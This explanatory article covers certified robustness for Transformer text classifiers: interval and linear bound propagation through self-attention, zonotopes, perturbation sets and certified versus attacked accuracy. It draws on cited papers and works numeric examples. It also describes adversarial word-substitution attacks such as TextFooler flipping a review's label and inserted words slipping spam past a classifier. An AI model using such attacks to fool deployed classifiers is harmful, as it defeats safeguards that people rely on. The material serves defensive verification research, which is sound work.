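# Certified robustness for Transformer text classifiers: bound propagation, randomised smoothing and the limits of their guarantees

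## What a robustness certificate says about a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed list of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or spam and legitimate e-mail. Many are Transformers, a type of neural network also used in large language models. They classify ordinary text accurately, but a small rewording that preserves the meaning can change their prediction. Researchers call the reworded text an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that a stated set of changed texts contains no adversarial example. Two families of methods, bound propagation and randomised smoothing, produce certificates for Transformers.

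### From five words to two class scores

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, give the example of a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used Transformer, that rates the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence.

To classify the review, the model first splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a marker token in front. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers learned in training, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The remaining steps are all arithmetic on the resulting vectors.

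The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. The first half of each block is self-attention, the only place where information moves from one token to another. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer. For tokens i and j it starts with a score,

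sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √m,

where m is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to one,

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ),

and the output for token i is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Suppose, with invented numbers and without the marker token, that "actor" has a score of 2 with "perfect", 1 with "performance" and 0 with each of the three remaining words. Its weights are then 0.56, 0.21 and three times 0.08. If the first score drops to 0, the weights become 0.15, 0.40 and three times 0.15. One changed score has moved all five weights.

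A block runs several of these attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs to the token's vector. The second half of the block is a feed-forward layer, which applies a linear map, a nonlinear function of each coordinate and a second linear map to each token's vector separately, then adds the result to that vector. Layer normalisation keeps the vectors on a comparable scale by subtracting the mean of each vector's coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned gain and offset. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives these formulas for GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks of 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers. GPT-2 normalises before each half of a block and BERT normalises after, but both use the same operations.

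After the last block, an output layer turns the marker token's vector into one score for each class, and a softmax converts the scores into percentages. With two classes, the percentages depend only on the margin, which is the difference between the two scores. A confidence of 99% in "positive" corresponds to a margin of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, in its favour.

Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" makes the same classifier rate the review negative with 100% confidence, which, allowing for rounding, means a margin of −5.3 or lower. The replacement changes only one input embedding. But that embedding supplies a query, a key and a value in the first attention layer, so the change reaches the output of every other token there, and from the second block onwards every vector in the network may differ.

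### Why testing does not settle the matter

A five-word review is short enough to check by trying every rewording. If each word has five alternatives, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 versions, and getting the same prediction for all of them proves the classifier robust to these rewordings. A 20-word review with five alternatives per word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, which would take about 116 years to check at a million texts a second. For film reviews from the IMDB website, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

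Testers therefore search for successful changes instead of enumerating every possible one. Morris and colleagues divide an attack program into a goal (usually a different predicted class), a transformation that proposes changes, constraints that reject unsuitable ones, and a search method that picks which changes to try. TextFooler, the program that found "spotless", proposes words with nearby embeddings, checks part of speech and sentence similarity, and replaces words greedily, starting with those most important to the prediction. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) reports that this kind of search reduced the accuracy of almost all its target models, including BERT, to below 10% while changing fewer than 20% of the words.

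A successful attack shows that the classifier can be fooled on one review. If an attack fails, another might still succeed, and how likely that is depends heavily on which program was used. Morris and colleagues ran five attack programs against one classifier, an LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network) that was right on 77.3% of unaltered sentences. Its accuracy was 64.6% under an attack called HotFlip and 2.2% under TextFooler. Somebody who had only HotFlip would have thought the classifier fairly robust. Training on the output of an attack helps mostly against that attack. Long training against DeepWordBug, which misspells words, raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 23.5% to 44.7%, but under TextFooler only to 13.4%.

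### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proof about one fixed model, one fixed input text, a perturbation set (all the changed inputs that the proof covers) and a property, here that the predicted class stays the same. The proof does not apply to a retrained model, a different input text or a larger perturbation set. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, presents the same structure in the notation of program verification, with a precondition on the inputs, a run of the network and a postcondition on the outputs. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition.

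For a classifier the property comes down to a sign. Write f_c(X) for the score of class c on input X, y for the class that the model predicts on the original text, and S for the perturbation set. For every other class c, consider the smallest margin over the whole set,

δ_c = min { f_y(X) − f_c(X) : X in S }.

If every δ_c is positive, class y has the highest score everywhere in S and the prediction cannot change. With two classes there is only one minimum to bound. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first verification method for Transformers, states the problem in this form. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does so in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so the method instead computes a number L that is provably no greater than the minimum. If L is positive, the minimum must be positive too,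 which completes the proof.

Suppose the true minimum margin for a review is 0.8. A method that computes a lower bound of L = 0.3 certifies the prediction. A cruder method might compute L = −0.4 and certify nothing, although the prediction is equally stable. An attack instead gives an upper bound on the minimum, such as 1.1, because every text it tries has a margin of at least 0.8. Its result would be conclusive only if it found a margin below zero, which would show that the prediction is not robust.

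### Certified accuracy and attacked accuracy

Over a whole test set, a model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its attacked accuracy, provided that the certificate and the attack use the same perturbation set. Attacked accuracy is the share of texts that the model still classifies correctly after particular attack programs have tried to change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof of stability exists. Correctness is a separate requirement because a wrong prediction can also be stable.

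Jia and colleagues measured both on 1,000 IMDB reviews, with lists of similar words as the perturbation set. Their attack was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly mutates and combines them. Their certificates came from interval bound propagation, which tracks a lowest and a highest possible value for each number inside the network. For a convolutional network, a simpler architecture than a Transformer, they found:

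| Training | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly reworded copies of the training texts | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Against the interval bounds themselves | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The last row gives the true figure to within a percentage point. In the middle row, almost 35% of the reviews survived the attack but were not certified. A stronger attack might have broken most of them, or the intervals may have been too wide to prove them robust. For the two baselines, the conference abstract by Jia and colleagues gives accuracies under attack of 12% and 41%, while the preprint gives 8% and 35%. For the network in the last row, computing certificates for all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over 3 hours.

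A normally trained network that classified most reviews correctly could still fail on a trivial change. It correctly classified one review beginning "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but switched to positive when the attack replaced "found" with "discovered".

### Soundness, completeness and chance

A sound method never certifies an input whose prediction can change within the perturbation set. If the method is also complete, every input it fails to certify has a counterexample in that set. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, counts certifying a truly robust input as a true positive, so soundness rules out false positives and completeness rules out false negatives.

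Complete methods translate the network into a system of constraints and pass it to a solver, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that such methods still do not scale to Transformers the size of BERT. The methods available for these models are sound but incomplete, so a failure to certify is ambiguous. Ataei notes that it could reflect either a weak certificate or a fragile model, and that nobody can tell which. Li and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the perturbation size that a complete method would certify.

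Some certificates hold only with high probability. A deterministic method never certifies an input whose prediction can change. Under the definition of Li and colleagues, a probabilistic method may wrongly certify such an input with probability at most α, a small number fixed in advance. Randomised smoothing is probabilistic in practice because it estimates a vote from random samples. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses 4,000 samples per text to compute a certificate and a confidence level of 95%, so α is 0.05. Running the procedure on 1,000 texts whose predictions could all be changed would produce at most 50 wrong certificates on average. The 5% limits the chance that random sampling produces a wrong certificate; it is not the proportion of changed texts that are dangerous or an attacker's success rate.

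### Four perturbation sets for text

Text has no obvious equivalent to changing every pixel of an image slightly, so researchers have settled on four different definitions of a small change.

The perturbation set closest to the image case is a ball around the embeddings. Shi and colleagues choose one or two positions in the sentence and let the embedding at each move by at most ε, while the others stay fixed. This set is convenient for calculus but hard to interpret, because it contains infinitely many points and almost none of them is the embedding of an actual word. A certificate covers a word swap only if the new word's embedding lies within ε of the old one. For changes at one position, Shi and colleagues searched the entire vocabulary for the nearest word that altered the prediction. That word was always further away than the certified radius, the largest ε for which their method could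 prove that the prediction stays the same.

A perturbation set built from synonym lists contains only real texts. Each position i has a list S(x, i) of permitted words, including the original, and the set contains every combination of choices. Jia and colleagues take up to eight neighbours of each word in a vector space built to keep antonyms apart, and at test time they drop substitutes to which a language model assigns much lower probability in context. A simpler alternative, giving each group of synonyms a single shared embedding, would merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would put 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". *SAFER* (2020) uses similar lists and notes that, without further information about the model, deciding whether a prediction is robust requires examining every candidate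 sentence. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) were the first to certify Transformers on long sequences in which every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms, where enumeration would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

A third choice drops the lists and limits the number of words changed. *CluCERT* (2025) defines the certified radius as a whole number d such that the prediction survives any replacement of at most d words. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the five-word review has 149,995 neighbours at Hamming distance one and about nine billion at distance two. The neighbours at distance one include "Terrible performance by the actor", so whether the texts in such a set keep the review's meaning is a separate question.

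A certificate based on Hamming distance covers word substitutions but no longer applies if a single word is inserted. Edit distance allows for this because it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. In an example from the CERT-ED paper, an attack program inserted two words into a spam message, which an unprotected classifier then failed to detect. The certificate for the protected classifier had a radius of three edits, so it covers the altered message and every other text within three edits of the original. Huang and colleagues split texts at spaces, so changing a whole word counts as one edit even if the model cuts that word into several tokens.

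Every text within d substitutions is also within d edits, so an edit-distance certificate implies a Hamming certificate of the same radius and covers many more texts. On a collection of news articles where both kinds had a median radius of six, the median Hamming certificate covered about 10³⁴·⁵ texts and the median edit-distance certificate at least 10³⁷·⁹. A certificate for synonym lists neither implies nor follows from one for a small Hamming radius, because the lists allow mild changes everywhere, while the radius allows drastic changes in a few places. Certified accuracies for the two are therefore not interchangeable.

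Bound propagation leaves the classifier unchanged and computes, layer by layer, bounds on its internal values that hold for every input in the perturbation set, ending with a lower bound on the margin. Randomised smoothing instead replaces the classifier with a vote over its predictions on many randomly altered copies of the text. It then uses the size of the majority to calculate how much the text can change with the outcome guaranteed to stay the same.

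## Pushing intervals and linear bounds through self-attention

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Jia and colleagues used for their certificates, is the simplest kind of bound propagation. It applies interval arithmetic to a neural network. It starts with the range of each input coordinate over the perturbation set, computes a new range after every operation and ends with a range for the margin.

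IBP is sound for Transformers, but on an ordinarily trained model its ranges become so wide that it certifies almost nothing. The verifier of Shi and colleagues therefore bounds each internal value between two linear functions of the input instead.

### Interval arithmetic on a small network

Three rules cover most of what a Transformer computes. For an affine layer Wx + b, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each input range as a centre μ and a radius r. The output range then has

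centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU, a common activation function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. It never falls as its input rises, so the new range runs from the ReLU of the old lower end to the ReLU of the old upper end. For a product xy, with x in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], the extremes lie at the corners, so one computes the four products of end points and keeps the smallest and the largest. For the feed-forward networks that Gowal and colleagues study, all of this costs about as much as running the network twice.

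Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)

g₁ = 4h₁ − 2h₂, g₂ = 2h₁ + h₂

output = −2·ReLU(g₁) + ReLU(g₂)

Let x₁ lie in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], so the centres are 0 and 1 and both radii are 2. Then 2x₁ + x₂ has centre 1 and radius 2·2 + 1·2 = 6, so its range is [−5, 7]. Similarly, −3x₁ + 4x₂ lies in [−10, 18]. ReLU cuts these ranges to [0, 7] for h₁ and [0, 18] for h₂. The next layer gives [−36, 28] for g₁ and [0, 32] for g₂, and the resulting bound on the output is [−56, 32], while its true range is about [−33, 18.9].

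Most of the excess comes from combinations that cannot occur. For g₂ to reach 32, h₁ must be 7 and h₂ must be 18 at once, but h₁ = 7 requires x₁ = 2 and h₂ = 18 requires x₁ = −2. The largest value g₂ actually takes is 20. An interval does not record which input produced which value, and *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, points out that the ranges therefore tend to widen as a network gets deeper.

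Subtracting the formulas for the class scores before computing bounds partly remedies this at the output layer. Suppose the two scores are 2h and h, with h in [1, 3]. Bounding them separately gives [2, 6] and [1, 3], which allows a margin as low as −1. Subtracting first gives a margin of h, which cannot fall below 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last linear layer with the subtraction. This works because both steps are linear, whereas attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values.

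Suppose an attention head has a one-dimensional query x and key 3 − x, where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The score x(3 − x) then rises from 1.89 to 2.09. Interval arithmetic places the key in [1.9, 2.1], so it bounds the score between 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 and 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31, which is three times as wide as the true range. The upper bound is too high because it pairs the largest query with the largest key, but the key is smallest when the query is largest.

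### Linear functions in place of numbers

A linear relaxation encloses a nonlinear operation between two linear functions. If the bounds on every internal value are linear functions of the input, contributions from the same input coordinate can cancel before the worst case is computed. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) presented this scheme as CROWN for feed-forward networks, and Shi and colleagues built on it.

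ReLU shows the idea. If its input z has a range [l, u] that lies wholly on one side of zero, ReLU is already linear there and the relaxation loses nothing. If l is negative and u positive, the upper bound is the straight line through the two end points,

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Shi and colleagues use slope 0 when u is smaller than |l| and slope 1 otherwise, to keep the gap small.

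In the example network, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ 0.58(2x₁ + x₂ + 5) and h₂ ≤ 0.64(−3x₁ + 4x₂ + 10). Adding twice the first to the second gives

g₂ ≤ 0.40x₁ + 3.74x₂ + 12.26.

The input x₁ has a coefficient of +2.33 through h₁ and −1.93 through h₂, and these mostly cancel, leaving +0.40. The linear upper bound has a maximum of 24.3, compared with 32 from intervals and a true maximum of 20.

Eventually a linear function a·x + b has to become a number. When the input moves by at most ε from a point x₀ in the ℓp norm, the lowest value is

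a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. Suppose a linear function equals 1 at x₀ and has coefficients 3 and 4. Its minimum over a ball of radius ε around x₀ is 1 − 5ε in the ℓ2 norm, 1 − 4ε in ℓ1 and 1 − 7ε in ℓ∞, so a radius means little unless one also knows the norm.

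### Two planes around a product

Attention needs a relaxation that CROWN did not have, because the products and quotients in attention combine two numbers that both vary with the input, whereas an activation function such as ReLU takes only one. Shi and colleagues call this cross-nonlinearity, a term from *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), which dealt with the same difficulty in LSTMs, where gates multiply one another. *POPQORN* enclosed each product between two planes and searched for good planes by gradient descent. On a server with 16 graphics processors, computing certified bounds for 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs that read four steps and a day for those that read 14.

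A Transformer would need far more of these searches. In the main models of Shi and colleagues, with four heads and a hidden size of 256, a 32-word sentence requires 32 × 32 × 256 = 262,144 multiplications per layer for the attention scores, and as many again for the weighted sums of values. They therefore derived formulas that give the planes at once:

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

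The first inequality comes from expanding (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, which holds because neither factor is negative within the ranges. The second follows in the same way from (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0. Shi and colleagues also prove that these planes are the best possible as measured by the volume between the plane and the surface z = xy over the rectangle of possible values. The main step of the proof shows that the gap is always smallest at a corner of the rectangle, so checking the four corners is enough to establish that a plane is valid.

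For the query x and key y = 3 − x, the ranges are [0.9, 1.1] and [1.9, 2.1], and the planes are

1.9x + 0.9y − 1.71 ≤ xy ≤ 2.1x + 0.9y − 1.89.

If x and y could vary independently, these planes would give [1.71, 2.31], the same range as the intervals. Writing the key in terms of x tightens the range. The lower plane becomes x + 0.99 and the upper one 1.2x + 0.81, and over x from 0.9 to 1.1 they give [1.89, 2.13]. The lower end is exact and the upper end is 0.04 too high.

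That 0.04 is the largest error the upper plane can make on this rectangle, and it equals the product of the two widths, 0.2 × 0.2. Doubling both widths would quadruple it. The planes are therefore very accurate for small perturbations, but quickly become less accurate when perturbations are large or several layers have widened the ranges.

A second upper plane, l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y, encloses the same volume. Shi and colleagues note the tie and use the first plane. In this example, the second plane would have given 0.8x + 1.21, whose maximum of 2.09 equals the true maximum. So a plane that is optimal for one product on its own may not be best when the query and key depend on the same input.

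An attention score is a sum of products, each multiplying a query coordinate by the matching key coordinate. The verifier bounds each product between two planes, then replaces the coordinates with their own linear bounds in terms of the input. For a lower bound on the score, it uses a coordinate's lower bound where the coefficient is positive and the upper bound where the coefficient is negative. Each score then has a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the input.

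### Softmax from exponentials and reciprocals

Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. Shi and colleagues break it into operations that have simple bounds. The exponential function and 1/x, for positive x, both curve upwards, so the line through the two end points of a range lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. They normally take the tangent at the midpoint. They treat a quotient x/y as the product of x and 1/y, so the planes that bound products apply. Bounding x/y directly is harder, because the smallest gap between a quotient and a plane need not be at a corner of the input region.

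The tangent to the exponential at a point d serves as its lower bound and crosses zero at d − 1. If the score's range extends below d − 1, the lower bound on the softmax denominator may be negative, in which case the reciprocal has no finite bound. Shi and colleagues therefore place the tangent point at the midpoint of the range or at l + 0.99, whichever is lower, where l is the lower end of the range. On a wide range, this makes the lower bound loose. For scores between 0 and 4, the tangent at 0.99 gives a lower bound of 10.8 at the upper end, where the exponential is 54.6. The upper bound is also loose, allowing 27.8 at a score of 2, where the true value is 7.4.

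The bounds work much better on a narrow range. Suppose we apply softmax to the score from the earlier example, which lies between x + 0.99 and 1.2x + 0.81, and a second token's score, which is fixed at 1.

1. The range of the score is [1.89, 2.13]. The tangent and the line through the end points put its exponential between 7.46x − 0.15 and 8.98x − 1.46.
2. Adding e¹ = 2.72 for the other token gives linear bounds on the denominator, which lies between 9.29 and 11.13.
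3. The tangent and the line for 1/x put the reciprocal of the denominator between 0.184 − 0.086x and 0.173 − 0.072x.
4. The product planes combine the exponential with the reciprocal. The attention weight of the first token lies between 0.10x + 0.61 and 0.49x + 0.27.

For x from 0.9 to 1.1, the last line gives a range of [0.70, 0.81], while the true weight lies between 0.71 and 0.75. Interval arithmetic applies the same formula to its score range of [1.71, 2.31], dividing a numerator in [5.5, 10.1] by a denominator in [8.2, 12.8] to get [0.43, 1.22]. The upper bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible attention weight, because interval arithmetic treats the numerator and denominator as unrelated, although the same exponential appears in both.

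The head's output is a sum of weights times values. Both factors can vary, so each term again needs two planes, and adding these up gives linear bounds on the output in terms of the perturbed embeddings. The verifier then concatenates the bounds from all the heads. Each output coordinate depends on relaxations of the query-key products, the exponentials, a reciprocal, the products for the division and the products with the values, and each relaxation adds some slack.

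### Backwards through feed-forward parts, forwards through attention

There are two ways to combine the relaxations of successive layers. Forward propagation bounds each layer by linear functions of the input, which it computes from the previous layer's bounds, as in the attention example above. Backward propagation starts at the value to be bounded and replaces each layer by linear bounds in terms of the layer before it, until the bounds depend only on the input. It resembles gradient backpropagation, but it passes back coefficients of bounds instead of gradients.

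The small network shows why the direction matters. Consider the lower bound on the output. Since g₂ is never negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the upper line for ReLU(g₁) on [−36, 28] is 0.4375g₁ + 15.75. Hence

output ≥ −0.875g₁ + g₂ − 31.5 = −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ − 31.5.

The hidden value h₁ has a coefficient of −3.5 through g₁ and +2 through g₂. Backward propagation adds these coefficients to get −1.5 before choosing a bound for h₁, and the final result is −42. Forward propagation bounds g₁ and g₂ separately before combining them. The bound on g₁ assumes a large h₁ while the bound on g₂ assumes h₁ = 0, and the result is −56.

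| Method | Lower bound on the output | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −56 | 32 |
| Linear bounds, forward | −56 | 24.3 |
| Linear bounds, backward | −42 | 24.3 |
| True range | −33 | 18.9 |

Shi and colleagues give a general version of this argument for feed-forward networks. In forward propagation, the difference between the coefficients of the upper and lower bounds grows with the absolute values of the weights at each layer. In backward propagation, the weights keep their signs, so positive and negative weights can cancel.

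Backward propagation would therefore be the natural choice for the whole network if self-attention did not create what Shi and colleagues call cross-position dependency. Attention mixes all the tokens of a sentence, so a backward pass through it must keep a matrix of coefficients for every pair of positions. The relaxations also need a numerical range for each value they enclose, so the verifier must start a backward pass at every sub-layer, not just at the output. With n tokens and D sub-layers, the number of matrices grows as D²n².

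Their algorithm uses forward propagation inside attention, where the bounds are functions of the perturbed embeddings alone. If only one word can change, each value in the attention layer needs coefficients only for that word's embedding. This takes on the order of Dn matrices, where D is the number of sub-layers and n is the number of tokens. In the other sub-layers, the algorithm works backwards to the nearest earlier attention layer and substitutes the bounds that layer's output already has in terms of the input. Positions don't mix along the way, so this takes on the order of D²n matrices. The total is smaller than D²n² by a factor of about n. With 20 sub-layers and 32 tokens, D²n² is 409,600, while D²n and Dn add up to 13,440.

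The saving depends on how many words may change. Xu and colleagues estimate that forward propagation takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary pass multiplied by the number of perturbed input coordinates. With 256-dimensional embeddings, perturbing one word affects 256 coordinates, while perturbing 32 words affects 8,192. Shi and colleagues justify their design by noting that an inconspicuous attack is unlikely to change many words.

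They tested the three arrangements on models with hidden sizes cut by 75%, because backward propagation throughout was too expensive for the larger ones. One position could change, and each run used a single graphics processor. The data were Yelp, a collection of customer reviews, and SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank of sentences from film reviews. These are the average certified radii in the ℓ2 norm and the run times:

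| Propagation | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward throughout | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Backward throughout | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Forward in attention, backward elsewhere | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The mixed method certifies almost as large a radius as fully backward propagation and runs five to seven times faster. The speedup is smaller than the number of matrices might suggest, presumably because running time also depends on the size of the matrices and on all the other computation. Forward propagation alone is twice as fast as the mixed method, but on Yelp it loses more than a third of the radius.

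### The certified radii

So far the perturbation size ε has been fixed. Finding the largest ε that the method can certify requires a search, usually a binary search, because the slopes of all the relaxations depend on the ranges and hence on ε. The verifier computes the lower bound on the margin for a value of ε, increases ε if the bound is positive, decreases it if not, and repeats.

For the main experiment, Shi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers from scratch on Yelp and SST, each with one, two or three Transformer layers. They had also removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, which made the bounds tighter. From each test set they drew ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words. They let the embedding at one position move, computed the certified radius, repeated this for every position in the sentence and averaged. For comparison they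 ran IBP on the same models and searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the label. The averages in the ℓ2 norm were:

| Data and layers | Accuracy | Radius from IBP | Radius from linear bounds | Distance to nearest label-changing word | Linear radius as share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 91.5% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 91.5% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
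| Yelp, 3 | 91.6% | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 | 83.2% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 | 83.5% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 3 | 83.9% | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

The linear bounds certify a radius more than a thousand times larger than IBP's with one layer and about a hundred million times larger with three. On Yelp, going from one layer to three shrinks the IBP radius by a factor of more than 400,000 and the linear radius by a factor of about seven. IBP also gives the same radius in all three norms, because the smallest box around an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is the same, and IBP keeps only the box after the first step.

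Most of the drop from 0.483 to 0.072 is more likely to come from looser bounds than from more fragile models, because accuracy and the distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly change as layers are added. The table is not enough to determine how much each contributes, since it only places the largest perturbation that a three-layer Yelp model tolerates between 0.072 and 1.090 on average. The true value may be well below 1.090, because a point in the ball that corresponds to no word might change the prediction at a smaller distance. The 7% share therefore does not mean that the certified radius is only 7% of the true one.

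Shi and colleagues consider the gap reasonable because the upper bounds were about ten times the lower ones in earlier work on feed-forward networks. That comparison holds for the SST models and the shallower Yelp models in the ℓ2 norm. For the three-layer Yelp model, the gap is a factor of 15 in ℓ2, about 30 in ℓ∞ and more than 50 in ℓ1. These figures are based on averages, but an attacker would choose the most sensitive position in the sentence, where the certified ℓ2 radii on Yelp fell to 0.384, 0.116 and 0.042 for one, two and three layers. Small differences mean little because only ten sentences were used for each model.

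If two positions can change at once, the radii shrink further. On sentences of at most 16 words, the average radius on Yelp was 0.290 for one layer and 0.035 for three. On SST, it was 0.229 for one layer and 0.083 for three. There is no nearest-word figure for comparison because there would be too many word pairs to try.

Although the radii are small, they carry information about the model. If a word's embedding can move only slightly before the proof fails, the prediction should depend on that word. Shi and colleagues tested this on 100 SST sentences with a one-layer model, dividing each radius by the length of the word's embedding. SST has human sentiment ratings for single words, from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), so they measured a word's importance by how far its rating was from the neutral value of 2. The words with the smallest radii scored 0.57 on average, compared with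 0.47 for the words with the largest gradients. The words with the largest radii scored 0.01, compared with 0.40 for those with the smallest gradients. On Yelp, the largest radii belonged mostly to full stops and "the".

### From balls to lists of synonyms

Linear bounds also work for perturbation sets made of real words, because only the final step, which turns a linear function into a number, has to change. The lower bound on the margin is a sum with one term per word. For each position, the verifier finds the permitted synonym that lowers the term the most. If at most δ words may change, the worst case combines the δ largest reductions, which Xu and colleagues compute by dynamic programming. Suppose the bound is 1.2 for the original review and the largest reductions at its five positions are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Two replacements leave at least 0.3 and three leave at least 0.1, so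 the prediction is safe against any three. Four could lower the bound to −0.1, so the method cannot certify the prediction against four replacements.

Xu and colleagues applied this to an ordinarily trained Transformer that classified 82.0% of SST test sentences correctly. They obtained these certified accuracies:

| Method | At most 1 word replaced | At most 3 words replaced | At most 6 words replaced |
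|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Linear bounds, forward | 60.6% | 40.5% | 35.0% |
| Linear bounds, forward with a backward pass from the output | 65.0% | 44.5% | 38.7% |

For an ordinarily trained LSTM with a slightly better accuracy of 84.9%, no method certified more than 0.6% of the sentences, even for a single replacement. So the Transformer was not harder to verify than the LSTM here, despite the products and quotients in attention. The IBP figure changes drastically once training takes the intervals into account, as it did for Jia and colleagues' convolutional network.

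### The state of the method in 2020

The algorithm of Shi and colleagues does not limit the number of layers, but they left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because, they said, the techniques of the time could not verify them tightly. Their results support this, since the certified share on Yelp fell from 48% to 7% within three layers, and those layers had only four heads, a hidden size of 256 and a simplified normalisation.

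Others have since improved on these bounds. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues reported average radii 28 times larger. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) verified more inputs with its relaxations of softmax than with the existing linear ones. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still starts from linear relaxations of self-attention, and it describes the verification of Transformers as at a very early stage.

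## Tighter relaxations and how loose attention bounds must remain

The linear bounds of Shi and colleagues lose precision wherever attention multiplies two varying numbers or applies softmax, and the losses accumulate across layers. From 2021 onwards, several groups tightened the bounds on one or other of these operations. Ataei has since proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can come close to the true worst case of every attention head, so some looseness must remain in any such method.

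### Zonotopes

DeepT, the verifier that Bonaert and colleagues presented in 2021, encloses the network's internal values in a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points that one can reach from a centre by moving along each of several fixed directions by an amount between −1 and 1. Every internal value then has the form

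c + b₁ε₁ + b₂ε₂ + …,

where c is its centre, the b's are coefficients and each ε, called a noise symbol, is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The value lies between c − Σ|bⱼ| and c + Σ|bⱼ|. All values share the same noise symbols, so contributions from the same source can cancel. Albarghouthi traces zonotopes to Girard's work of 2005 on verifying systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

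Affine layers lose nothing. In the earlier example, a query x between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1 + 0.1ε, and the key 3 − x becomes 2 − 0.1ε. Their sum is exactly 3, whereas intervals would give [2.8, 3.2]. For ReLU, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), enclose the function between two parallel lines and introduce a new noise symbol for the gap between them. On a range [l, u] that contains zero, this gives

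ReLU(z) = λz + μ + με_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

The zonotope has the same upper line as linear relaxation, so the upper bound on g₂ in the previous section's small network is again 24.3. Its lower line has to be parallel to the upper one, which makes the lower bound on g₂ looser: −4.5, compared with 0 from plain intervals.

Zonotopes are well suited to the products in attention. Multiplying two values out gives

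(c₁ + Σ aᵢεᵢ)(c₂ + Σ bⱼεⱼ) = c₁c₂ + Σ (c₁bᵢ + c₂aᵢ)εᵢ + Σ Σ aᵢbⱼεᵢεⱼ.
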